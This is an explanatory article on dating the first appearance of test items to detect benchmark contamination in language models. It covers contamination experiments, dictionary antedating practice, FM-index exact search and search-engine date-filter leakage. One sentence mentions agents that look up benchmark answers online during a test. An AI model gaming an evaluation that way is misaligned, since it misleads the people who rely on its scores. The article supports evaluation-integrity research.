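# Dating the first appearance of text to detect benchmark contamination

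## What is benchmark contamination, and what can a date show about it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to measure some ability of a language model. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MATH of competition problems with worked solutions. A test item is one question together with its reference answer or solution. Contamination means that test items, their solutions or close equivalents were in the model's training data. A contaminated score may overstate how well the model handles questions that are new to it.

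*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had the answer key beforehand, but nobody can tell from the mark which student had the key. Language models are even harder to judge because outsiders can rarely inspect their training data.

Dates offer a partial solution to this problem. If a question was written after the model's training data ends, the model cannot have learned it in training. But applying this test requires knowing when a text first appeared, and that date is unknown for most texts.

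### How test items reach a model

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it gathered from the web by automatic crawlers. In post-training, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or tasks in which it earns a reward for a correct result (reinforcement learning). The training cutoff is the developer's stated end date for the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a specifications page for the model of that name, lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026.

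Test items can enter the training data in pretraining or post-training. People post benchmarks online, and crawlers collect them. Post-training data often comes from curated or machine-written collections, which can also contain benchmark questions. The technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check of post-training data against 30 benchmarks. The developers found and removed material related to 1,808 questions (6.0% of the total) from 22 of the benchmarks. The samples containing this material made up about 0.09% of the data.

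Exposure to test questions inflates scores because training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts it trains on. After enough repetitions, the model can produce the memorised solution from the opening of a question. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, showed this by pretraining small models on corpora that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near those of clean models up to about ten copies, then rose sharply to the maximum at around a hundred. Rewording the problems while keeping the numbers eliminated the gain, as did changing the numbers while keeping the wording, which showed that the models had not learned mathematics from the copies.

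Their models were tiny by current standards, with at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports inflation in a larger model too. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 14,000 samples, including three copies of six benchmarks, averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean samples. The gain was uneven. The score rose from 21.67% to 40% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but did not change on AMC 2023, another competition.

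### Four things that can leak

The mildest leak is the question alone. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, call this input contamination and distinguish it from the leak of a question with its answer. Machine translation can be used to compare the two, because the source sentence is the question and the reference translation is the answer. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted translation test sets into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Source and translation together raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the reference translation. Either one alone gave small and inconsistent gains. This suggests that a question alone inflates scores much less than a question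 with its answer, at least in translation. The same may not hold for mathematics, and questions posted in forums tend to attract answers, which can leak with them.

A solution can also appear separately from its question. Contest organisers may publish the problems in spring and the solutions in autumn, on different pages. Or the answer may be in the document that the question was based on. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. Keeping its questions secret does not prevent contamination, because the case reports are in ordinary web crawls.

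Finally, semantic duplicates are texts equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One of their examples is an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The task is to flatten a nested list, turning lists within lists into one plain list. The reference solution keeps a stack of lists still to be unpacked, while a training document they found uses a function that calls itself on every inner list. The two programs share hardly a line of code. Standard filters miss most such pairs because they look for shared strings.

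These leaks can happen at different times. A question may first appear in May, its solution in September, and a semantic duplicate ten years earlier. An auditor who dates only the question therefore misses the other routes by which the answer could have reached the model.

### The logic of three dates

Three symbols make the reasoning easier to follow:

- F is the first appearance, the true date on which a text first became available.
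- A is the first attestation, the earliest dated occurrence that anyone has found.
- C is the end of the model's training data.

The distinction between F and A comes from historical dictionaries. Merriam-Webster's *What does the date in a dictionary entry mean?* complains that readers take the date of first known use for the moment of coinage, when it only marks the earliest evidence found so far. Finding an older example is called antedating, and it moved the dictionary's date for "frenemy" from 1954 to 1891. Occasionally F and A coincide. Horace Walpole announced in a letter that he had just invented "serendipity", so nobody expects to find an earlier use.

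Applying this to test items is largely an analogy. Contamination researchers do compare benchmark release dates with training cutoffs, but a release date is just one attestation. *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary* (2023) reports that the dictionary's revisers search systematically for older attestations for every entry. A similar search for test items is still mostly a proposal.

If A is correctly dated, F cannot be later than A. When A falls before C, we therefore have

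F ≤ A < C,

and the text was available for collection before the training data ended. When A falls after C, the inequality F ≤ A says nothing about which side of C the first appearance lies on. To show that an item is clean, one needs a bound from the other direction: an earliest possible date, E, before which the text cannot have existed. Historians call this a *terminus post quem* and get it from such things as the newest coin in a grave. If E falls after C, then

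C < E ≤ F,

and the text was not there to be collected.

A single dated page can establish that a text was available, but no number of failed searches can rule that out. The earliest date found also depends on where people have looked. Examining the OED's *First quotations* (2018) notes that the more quotations the dictionary gathered for a period, the more first uses its editors tended to find there. Searching only English web pages would presumably skew the dates of test questions in a similar way.

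It also matters that A is correctly dated. If someone added a puzzle in 2025 to a page that still carries the date 2021, the printed date is too early and puts no limit on F. Crawl dates are safer, but easy to misread. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?* that the year of a crawl is when a crawler collected the page, and the content may be much older. A copy in a 2019 crawl proves that the text existed by 2019, but it could have been online since 2009.

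### Four invented cases

Suppose that a model's training data ends on 30 June 2025, and that a new benchmark comes out that October.

A reader finds one item, a puzzle about three clocks, with its solution on a school mathematics club's page that a web archive copied in March 2023. The item had looked safe based on its release date, but A is now March 2023, well before C, and the puzzle was available to crawlers for more than two years.

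Another item concerns ferry timetables, and nobody has found a trace of it before October 2025. It may still not be new, because its author may have half-remembered it from a newsletter that somebody typed into a forum in 2016. A falls after C, but F could fall on either side of C, so we can't draw a conclusion yet. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form for benchmark scores that accepts "unknown" as an entry, and that is the right entry for this item.

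A third item is about how many votes the winner of a September 2025 town election received. Nobody could have reported the count in June, so E falls after C and the model cannot have learned the answer in training. This works only because the answer depends on the event. If the item only mentioned the election and required a percentage calculation, a semantic duplicate could be decades old even though the wording was new.

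In the last case, the model is given the first few words of a long item from the October benchmark and recites the rest, then the reference solution, including a misspelt name. A capable model can solve a new problem, but it will not arrive at someone else's spelling mistake by reasoning. Angulo and colleagues describe agents that find benchmark answers online during a test, but if this model had no web access, the text must have been in its training data. Either the item is older than its supposed first appearance, or the training data runs later than the developer's stated cutoff, which is not always exact. The recital doesn't show which date is wrong. Finding an older copy of the item would show that its supposed date was wrong, though the cutoff might be wrong as well.

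### Available, included, score raised

Showing that A falls before C supports the claim that the text was available. Two further claims are that the text was in the training data and that it raised the score. Each claim presupposes the one before it, so proof that the text was unavailable refutes all three, but proof that it was available leaves the other two open. Availability is the easier conclusion to reach, but also the weaker one. The stronger conclusion, that the text was unavailable, requires an earliest possible date, which a timeless mathematics problem does not usually have.

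Available texts may be missing from training data because crawlers skip pages and developers filter and deduplicate what they collect. The direct check is to search the data, if one can get it. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* that none of the ten leading models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 had a disclosed training set. Even with full access, the result depends on what counts as a match. In their definition, a model M has seen an item x if its training data D contains some text x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1, where b is a test of sameness that the researcher chooses. A strict b accepts only near-verbatim copies and a loose one also accepts paraphrases, so two auditors can search the same corpus correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

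Researchers without access to a model's training data can try to infer whether it included a text from the model's behaviour, often from the probabilities the model gives to the text's words. This is called membership inference. Benchmark creators can also place a canary string, which is a unique string, in a document so that developers can filter the document out or others can later recognise the string in a trained model.

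*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) stresses that finding an item in the corpus still does not prove that it affected an answer. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers contaminate models on purpose. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into pretraining data between 4 and 144 times and compared scores on those questions with scores on held-out questions. Four repetitions gave a 774-million-parameter model an advantage of 15 percentage points when it was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling. A smaller model trained on fifteen times the Chinchilla amount showed no measurable advantage from twelve repetitions, because further training on fresh text had erased the effect.

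How completely the effect fades is less clear. Bordt and colleagues found that even 144 repetitions could be forgotten, but in a replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect at 144 repetitions remained statistically significant. The effect can also return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) placed five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones, so an audit of the pretrained models alone would have missed the effect. After post-training on uncontaminated data, a gap of more than 2 points reappeared in nearly every comparison, and it reached 4 points for the smallest model.

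Su and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing eight otherwise similar models, each trained on web pages from a single crawl year between 2017 and 2024. If copies of a benchmark spread across the web after its release, models from later years should assign higher probability to its correct answers. They detected no such shift. They also searched a sample of the training text for runs of 13 words shared with test items. Matches were rare, and most came from source pages such as WikiHow rather than from answer keys. The sample was too small to rule out contamination, but a benchmark can evidently be public for years without a detectable effect on scores.

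Most auditors have no such family of models, so they use time-split evaluation, which compares one model's scores on items published before its training cutoff with its scores on items published afterwards. Contamination would produce a lower score on the later items, but those items may also just be harder.

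## How do lexicographers date the first use of a word, and how often are they wrong?

The Oxford English Dictionary (OED) illustrates each sense of a word with dated quotations, beginning with the earliest one its editors know. The first edition came out in instalments between 1884 and 1928, and the second in 1989. Since 2000 the editors have been revising the whole text for a third edition. They have rechecked the first dates of tens of thousands of words, so we can count how many of those dates have changed.

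### From volunteer readers to text databases

The founders of the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) planned to find first uses by reading every book ever written. Volunteers did the reading. According to Hoffmann's *Using the OED quotations database as a corpus*, they collected more than five million quotations, about 1.8 million of which went into the first edition.

Their reading was uneven. Merriam-Webster's editors point out that most people would rather read *King Lear* than a scientific treatise or a shipping manifest, though dull documents often contain the earlier use. James Murray, who became the OED's editor in 1879, asked his readers to copy out ordinary words as well as unusual ones, but he still had too few examples of the ordinary ones. Examining the OED's *Directions to readers 1879* notes that he had to make some up himself.

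The revisers of the Oxford English Dictionary have also read wills, account books, diaries and letters, but full-text search has probably made more difference, because it can find a word that no reader was looking for. The dictionary's staff found their earliest example of "foreclose" as an intransitive verb in a quotation that someone had collected for the entry on "mortgagee".

A search also has to allow for old spellings. Podhajecka (2015), in *Remarks on the Documentation in OED3*, looked for earlier uses of cooking terms in Google Books. The OED's first quotation for "olykoek", a kind of doughnut, was from 1809. Podhajecka found the word in a New York magazine from 1795, spelled "oly-cooks", which an exact search for the headword would miss. Some historical databases now automatically search for a period's likely spellings and inflections.

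### Which date, and which word?

Editors check an early find before adding it to the dictionary. A volunteer transcribing old manuscripts found "a white lye" in a letter of 1567, when the OED's first evidence for "white lie" dated from 1741. In a blog post reproduced in *OED3 quotation collection*, part of the research website Examining the OED, the dictionary's deputy chief editor, Philip Durkin, explained why the entry did not change immediately. The editors first had to decide how to cite the letter and, most importantly, how to date it. In a full revision, bibliographers check each example's date and wording, while other specialists look at its spelling, meaning and origin.

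Dating is hardest for texts that survive only as later copies. For medieval sources, the OED now gives the date of the manuscript followed by the estimated date of composition. The first edition dated the poem *Pearl* to about 1325, and the OED now labels it "c1400 (?c1380)". Electronic searches of the dictionary use only the manuscript date. Examining the OED's *1150-1499 in OED3* gives the example of "mid face", from the longer version of Julian of Norwich's *Revelations of Divine Love*. Julian probably wrote it around 1400, but the phrase appears under 1650 because the surviving manuscripts date from about then.

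Lexicographers assign some dates by rule. *1500-1699 in OED3*, from Examining the OED, reports that more than 17,000 Shakespeare quotations moved to 1615 in electronic searches when the OED's editors adopted a single date for all his posthumously published works. Shakespeare died in 1616, and the text of many of these quotations first appears in the First Folio of 1623.

Even when a quotation is securely dated, the editors must decide whether it contains the same word. Podhajecka found "oily cakes" in a 1724 story that mentions the Low Countries. The phrase looks like an English rendering of the Dutch word behind "olykoek", so the editors put the quotation in square brackets, which mark a forerunner of the word rather than a use of it. The quotation must also be in English to count as a first use. "Nasi goreng", the fried rice dish, appears in a German publication of 1839, but that does not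 antedate the OED's first English example, from 1924.

### How many dates changed

David-Antoine Williams, in *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary*, compared about 96,000 revised entries, as they stood in June 2022, with the same entries in the 1989 edition. He left out words that the 1989 edition dated before 1200. In the early 2000s the revisers moved the first date earlier in 38% to 44% of entries. The rate began to climb steeply in 2007, averaged 66% by the middle of 2013 and then stayed between 62% and 66%.

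Williams attributes most of the jump to new databases and better ways of searching them. Google Books reached 10 million volumes in 2010, and large collections of early printed books and newspapers opened or expanded around the same time. Williams found no sign that the rise came from a change in how the editors chose entries. They worked alphabetically from the letter M until 2009 and then began to use other criteria, but the rise started two years before that change.

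The early rate may be slightly too high, because the editors went back to some of the first revised entries and antedated them again. A reader of Williams's earlier blog post, *OED Antedating OED* (The Life of Words), pointed this out. Williams agreed, but had no copy of the revised entries as first published.

Most antedatings were fairly small, with 84% to 88% of those in the early 2000s being less than fifty years. The average grew from 51 years at the start of the project to 72 by the end of 2014, and was about 64 in the last two years of the data. A few very large shifts raise these averages, so the median is 25 to 30 years lower. Overall, 9.8% of entries moved back by at least a century and 0.5% by at least four centuries.

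In 1980, after studying the OED's treatment of Shakespeare and his contemporary Thomas Nashe, Jürgen Schäfer predicted that researchers could antedate 40% of the dictionary's entries, 70% of them by less than fifty years. The rate in the first years of revision was very close to 40%, though Williams suspects this was partly coincidence, because several of Schäfer's assumptions do not fit the dictionary as a whole. The rate rose far above his prediction once the databases became available, so it evidently depends on the search tools of the time.

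Finding an earlier example of a word does not make the old date false as evidence. The 1741 example of "white lie" showed that the phrase was first used in or before 1741, and this is still true now that the letter of 1567 has moved the limit earlier.

A date that moves later is more worrying, because it may mean that the old limit was unsound. This happened in 12% to 15% of revised entries, even though professional editors had accepted the old dates, and the share hardly changed over the project. Sometimes the editors had redated a manuscript or a play. In other cases they decided that the old first quotation did not illustrate the word, or they moved it to a different entry. Under "abscess", for example, they relabelled the earliest quotation as relevant but not directly illustrative. Some of these changes reflect a new way of dividing up entries rather than a plain error.

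Dates that revision left unchanged can also be wrong. Williams estimates that, among the roughly 51,000 entries revised before 2007, just under half of those with unchanged dates could now be antedated. Podhajecka (2010), in *Antedating headwords in the third edition of the OED*, tested revised entries for 129 terms related to dancing and found earlier full-text evidence for half of them. The cooking study antedated 76 of 95 terms, but the editors accepted antedatings for 56, so a search hit is only a candidate. Both studies used small samples of specialised vocabulary, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

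### Catalogue dates that are too early

Dates from Google Books call for caution because they were often wrong. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg collected examples in 2009 in Language Log's *Google Books*. A search for "internet" in books dated before 1950 gave 527 hits. Google Books dated a 1901 book to 1574, apparently because software had read that year off a picture of a bookplate. It dated an 1890 book about London to 1774, which came from an advertisement for a firm founded that year. Jon Orwant of Google replied that about 250,000 books had the date 1899 because a supplier seemed to have used that year to mean "no date".

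Michel, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, measured errors in Google Books' publication dates while preparing a dataset of word frequencies. In a random sample of 100 uncleaned records, 27 dates were more than five years off. Most errors involved volumes containing several works, especially journals, many of which carried the year of their first issue. After the team filtered out journals and other serials, the error rate was 5.8% in a sample of 1,000 books. The comparison is rough because the two samples covered different periods. Google has also corrected many records since 2009. James and Weiss (2012), in *An Assessment of Google Books’ Metadata*, report errors in 36% of 400 records, but they counted mistakes in the author, title and publisher as well as the year.

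A catalogue that is accurate overall can still mislead someone looking for first uses. If a phrase came into use in 1920, every hit dated before 1920 is an error, and those are the hits the searcher looks at first. Nunberg searched for "candy bar" in books dated before 1920 and found that 46 of the 66 hits were misdated. As he acknowledged, the proportion in the whole collection was surely much lower.

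Dates can also be too late, usually because the library holds a reprint. In *Estimating the Date of First Publication in a Large-Scale Digital Library*, Bamman, Carney and colleagues (2017) checked books from HathiTrust, a digital library that combines the collections of several universities. Between 7% and 11% of the books, depending on the sample, had a catalogue date at least ten years away from their first publication. They grouped records that shared the first 25 characters of both title and author and gave every copy the earliest date in its group, which cut the average error in a random sample from 3.12 to 2.36 years.

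The repair cannot recover an edition that the library lacks. HathiTrust's oldest *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, is the third edition of 1817, four years after the first. For an auditor of test items, dating a text too late in this way is less of a problem than dating it too early, which can make a clean item look contaminated. A reprint's date is still a correct upper limit on the text's first appearance, though a looser one than necessary.

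### A first date partly measures the search

Schäfer was the first to notice that the OED has more first uses from periods with more quotations. In Hoffmann's count, the number of quotations peaks in the early seventeenth century, drops considerably in the eighteenth, and then climbs to more than 10,000 a year when the first edition was in preparation. Because the volunteers collected less from the years after about 1700, a drop in first uses in those years doesn't necessarily mean that English speakers were inventing fewer words.

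A single book can distort the record. John Palsgrave's bilingual dictionary supplies 5,409 of the OED's 7,218 quotations for 1530, according to Examining the OED's *Outline of the language*. Merriam-Webster's editors describe a similar spike of supposedly new words in 1755, the year Samuel Johnson published his dictionary. Johnson had recorded words already in use, and later researchers found his dictionary a convenient place to look for them.

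The correlation alone cannot prove that more searching produces more recorded first uses, because a lively period might produce both more new words and more books worth quoting. But the rise in antedatings after 2007 is hard to explain that way, since only the means of searching had changed. The revised dictionary's use of a neglected writer, Julian of Norwich, also supports Schäfer. The first edition did not quote her at all. By September 2020 the revised dictionary had 33 quotations from the shorter version of her book, and nine of them were the first evidence for a word or a sense.

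Large parts of the record are still hard to search. *Dates and Dating of Sources and Entries* (2020), a guide to the dates on an etymology website, says that most printed texts remain undigitised and that much of the rest is in separate commercial databases. A failed search therefore means little without a list of the places searched. A comment under Williams's blog post recalls that in 1986 a member of the OED's staff despaired of finding "the thin red line" in a text from the Crimean War. Somebody later found it in *The Times* of January 1855.

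### When people invent the same word twice

Some very long antedatings connect two words that have little to do with each other. The longest that Williams had found by the time of the blog post was 936 years, for "out-half". The 1989 edition had the rugby position, first recorded in 1949, and the revisers added an Old English use meaning "the outside" to the same entry. Rugby players most likely joined "out" and "half" afresh rather than taking the term from Old English, a process that historians of language call independent recoinage.

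The revisers moved "tit" back by almost as much, 903 years, but on better evidence. They found it used to mean "breast" in Old English, in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and in 1862. The gaps are still long, but the meaning is the same throughout. Williams considers long antedatings most informative when continuous use connects the old date with the new one.

An early use of a word may be unconnected to later uses, even when the meaning is identical. Merriam-Webster's editors mention that "OMG" appears in an early twentieth-century letter from a head of the British Admiralty, who spelled out "Oh my God" beside it. They know of no further use for about eighty years, and the people who began typing it at the end of the century probably had not read the letter. The letter is the correct first attestation, but it would be misleading to treat it as the start of continuous use.

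### What carries over to test items

Dictionary practice suggests several habits for dating test items, though these are analogies and not established steps of a contamination audit. The simplest is to record how the search was done along with the earliest date found. The entry would list the phrases tried, the archives and languages covered, the day of the search and the searches that found nothing. Another auditor could then repeat the search when a new archive opens, or look where the first auditor did not.

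An auditor should also expect antedating, especially if the only evidence for an item's date is the benchmark's own release. Evidence of an older text often comes from another text that presupposes it. In another comment, the reader who recalled "the thin red line" describes how the OED's revisers found "unmacadamized" in a source older than their first example of "macadamized". People name a road surface before they describe roads that lack it, so the revisers searched again and found an earlier "macadamized". Similarly, a forum post correcting the answer to a puzzle shows that the puzzle was already circulating.

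Form and sense need separate dates. A test item's form is its wording, and its sense is the problem together with its answer. For example, one author who asks "How many squares are there on a chessboard?" may want 64, while another may want 204, which counts the larger squares as well. An old page with the same wording and the answer 64 does not leak the second author's item. But a puzzle book that asks for all the squares of any size in an eight-by-eight grid gives away the answer, even though its wording is different. An auditor who records only the earliest matching string would date the old page instead of the puzzle book.

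When a word has been coined twice independently, a historian can set aside the earlier coinage. But a benchmark question that was independently reinvented can still be contaminated, because a model may learn from the earlier version even if the benchmark's author never saw it.

The dictionary's percentages do not carry over to benchmarks. Test items are usually much longer and more distinctive than words, so an exact match of a whole item is easier to find and unlikely to be a coincidence. Podhajecka's failures were mostly short or common words such as "pin" and "purse", which returned thousands of irrelevant hits. But a long question can be rephrased in far more ways than a word can be spelled. Words also tend to circulate in speech before anyone writes them down. A question written for a new benchmark may have no earlier history, while one copied from an old textbook may have decades of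 it, so the antedating rate would depend heavily on where the benchmark's questions came from.

Lexicographers also work on a longer time scale. Schäfer regarded antedatings of less than fifty years as fairly trivial for the history of English. For an auditor, a shift matters only if it carries an item across the training cutoff, so a shift of three weeks can matter more than one of thirty years. Web pages, unlike printed books, can also change or disappear, and archives keep only some versions.

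Researchers would therefore have to measure the antedating rate for test items directly. They could draw a random sample from a benchmark, search the same list of archives for every item, and count how many had appeared before the release date. They would need to report exact copies separately from equivalent problems, and to say how many of the earlier dates they confirmed by checking the page itself.

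## How can the first appearance of a test question or answer be dated?

Dating a test item means finding two limits on its first appearance: the first attestation as the later limit and, where there is one, the earliest possible date as the earlier limit. An auditor can look for both in four steps:

1. Choose distinctive strings from the question and, separately, from the answer or solution.
2. Search for exactly those strings in web crawls with known collection dates.
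3. Look up the matching pages in web archives and version histories, to see when the text first stood on them.
4. Record the interval, the evidence for each end, and every place searched, including those that gave nothing.

Contamination researchers already do the second step on a large scale. Giving each item a date range is mostly a proposal, modeled on what dictionaries and patent offices do.

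### Choosing the strings

One example is the first problem of the 2024 AIME I, a mathematics contest for American school students. It belongs to AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems that developers use as a benchmark. Art of Problem Solving's wiki page *2024 AIME I Problems* gives the problem, which begins with a woman called Aya who walks nine kilometres every morning and then stops at a coffee shop.

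The name, the walk and the coffee shop together make a good search string, but including the number can make the search miss copies of the question. The wiki's source text has the 9 between dollar signs, which mark it as a formula. Another site may leave out the dollar signs, and software that extracts text from web pages may drop the formula altogether. A run of plain words, such as "stops at a coffee shop afterwards", is a safer search string.

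Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. An answer such as 204 is useless as a search string because it appears on millions of pages, so the auditor has to search for a sentence from a worked solution, or find the question first and read the rest of the page for the answer.

Short questions also cause false matches. "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a question in CSQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same words in an unrelated dialogue about someone being late.

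### How exact search works

Reading a whole web crawl for every query would take far too long, so the search engine Infini-gram mini uses an index. The index covers 46 terabytes of text from the Pile and DCLM-baseline, two published pretraining collections, and from three crawls that the Common Crawl Foundation made between January and March 2025.

The index is of a type called an FM-index, which biologists use to search genomes. The word "banana" is enough to show how it works. Add an end mark, #, list every ending of the word in alphabetical order, and note which character comes before each ending:

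| Row | Ending | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | a |
| 1 | a# | n |
| 2 | ana# | n |
| 3 | anana# | b |
| 4 | banana# | # |
| 5 | na# | a |
| 6 | nana# | a |

An ending of the word starts at each "ana", and alphabetical order puts those endings next to each other, in rows 2 and 3. The right-hand column alone is enough to find them, and it compresses well because similar letters tend to cluster in it.

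The search runs backwards through the query. The last letter of "ana" is a, and the endings that start with a are in rows 1 to 3. The characters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. The two endings that start with "na" are in rows 5 and 6, and both have an a before them, so "ana" also occurs twice.

In general, suppose the current block starts at row s and stops just before row e. Putting a character c in front of the string gives a new block:

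s′ = C(c) + rank(c, s)

e′ = C(c) + rank(c, e)

Here C(c) is the number of characters in the text that sort before c, and rank(c, i) is the number of times c appears in the right-hand column above row i. For the step from "a" to "na", s = 1 and e = 4. Five characters sort before n, no n appears above row 1, and two appear above row 4. The new block therefore starts at row 5 and stops before row 7. Its length, 2, is the number of times "na" occurs in the text.

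The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus. A query of 1,000 bytes took about 8 seconds on one of the 2025 crawls and 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline. To save space, the index stores the position of only every 32nd row and computes the others as needed. It is 44% of the size of the text, while an earlier, simpler kind of index was six times the size of the text.

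A hit can also come with a date, because the system indexes information about each document. Xu and colleagues found a question from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in a DCLM-baseline document that Common Crawl had collected in week 47 of 2018, so the question was online by that November. ARC had come out earlier the same year, so the date doesn't show that the question was online before the benchmark.

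### What the contamination rates show

To measure contamination, Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at every word. They then calculated the share of strings that occur anywhere in the corpus:

η = strings found at least once / all strings

They call a question dirty if η is at least 80%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and clean below 20%. They search only for the question, or for the passage in reading tests, because answers are often too short.

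Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, extends the results to later crawls. These are some of its percentages of dirty questions:

| Benchmark | Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Crawl, week 5 of 2025 | Week 18 | Week 21 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
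| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |

The GSM8K row shows the risk of relying on one crawl. An auditor who searched only the week 18 crawl would have reported that GSM8K was nearly clean, yet three quarters of its questions turned up in the week 21 crawl, in May 2025. The share fell again by late June because each crawl visits a different selection of pages, and a single page with a copy of the test set can account for most of the matches. Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K hits in the week 5 crawl to one dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A single source probably also explains the jump in week 21, since MGSM, which consists of GSM8K questions in several languages, rose to 72.8% in the same crawl.

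The AIME row shows how the choice of corpora limits the dates one can find. Three of the 30 problems were dirty in the week 5 crawl, and one of those hits came from the Art of Problem Solving site. The monitor has no crawls from 2023 or 2024, so it cannot date any problem from this contest to before January 2025, a year after the contest took place. Another 13 problems were only suspicious. Differences in how websites write formulas may account for some of these, because a single differing dollar sign prevents a match on every 50-character string that contains it.

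Most matches included the answer. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the dirty questions by the text around the match. It found the question with its exact answer in 82.6% of cases in DCLM-baseline and 58% in the week 5 crawl, and no answer in 10.9% and 30.2%, respectively. The model was given only about 850 characters of each document, so it would have missed answers further down the page.

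What a hit proves depends on the corpus. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are training sets. If a developer trained a model on all of DCLM-baseline, a hit there shows that the question was in the model's training data, whereas a hit in a general crawl shows only that the question was available.

### Why a date filter is not enough

One way to date a question or answer is to search for it with an ordinary search engine and limit the results by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well date filters work for evaluating forecasting models. Researchers often test these models on events that have already happened, and let them read only web pages from before the forecast date. If the filter lets later information through, a model can look up the outcome.

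They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each with a language model's help, and limited Google results to pages from before the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored every page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the question opened) to 4 (the page gives the answer).

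| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with major later information on at least one page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the direct answer on at least one page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because the older pages had had more time to change.

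The figures for whole questions may be somewhat too high. One page out of about a hundred is enough for a question to count as leaked, so a few false alarms can raise the figures a lot. The team compared the model's scores with human scores on 134 pages, and people agreed with the model on 18 of the 23 pages it had marked as giving the answer.

A second experiment suggests that most of the leaks were real. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions and measured its errors with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 when given leak-free pages and 0.108 when given the pages that leaked most. But the same model had chosen those pages knowing the outcomes, so it may have favoured pages that happened to suggest the right answer.

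These percentages do not carry over to test items, but the causes do. El Lahib and colleagues describe four, and they affect a first attestation in different ways:

- **Updated pages.** A database of North Korean missile tests went online in 2017, and its editors were still adding launches in 2023. A string from a 2023 entry would appear to date from 2017.
- **Sidebars.** An article from 2016 had a list of related stories next to it, including one about a launch in December 2023. The article's date is right, but it does not apply to the list.
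- **Wrong timestamps.** One page's stated last update was in 2020, yet its text mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Here the content exposes the error. A timeless mathematics problem on the same page would have given no such clue.
- **Telling omissions.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. An omission cannot produce a false first attestation, since there is no string to find. But a page like this can give away an answer that an exact search would miss.

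The first three causes make a text look older than it is. A page's date may not apply to every sentence on it, so an auditor has to find out when the particular sentence appeared.

The search engine also uses current information to rank old pages. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. The ranking affects which old pages a searcher sees first, but not their dates.

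One remedy is to save the pages at the time. The forecasting company FutureSearch stores 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question when it asks it, and later lets its models search only those pages, according to its *Backtesting with LLMs*. Benchmark creators could similarly save their search results on the day of release. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such frozen copies but did not test them.

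### Which timestamps to trust

| Evidence | What it dates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Archive capture or crawl record | The content stored at that moment | Often much later than the first appearance; an archived page may combine parts from different times |
| Forum timestamp | The moment of posting | The author may have edited the post since |
| Repository commit | The moment a programmer recorded a change | The programmer can set the date, and the repository may have been private |
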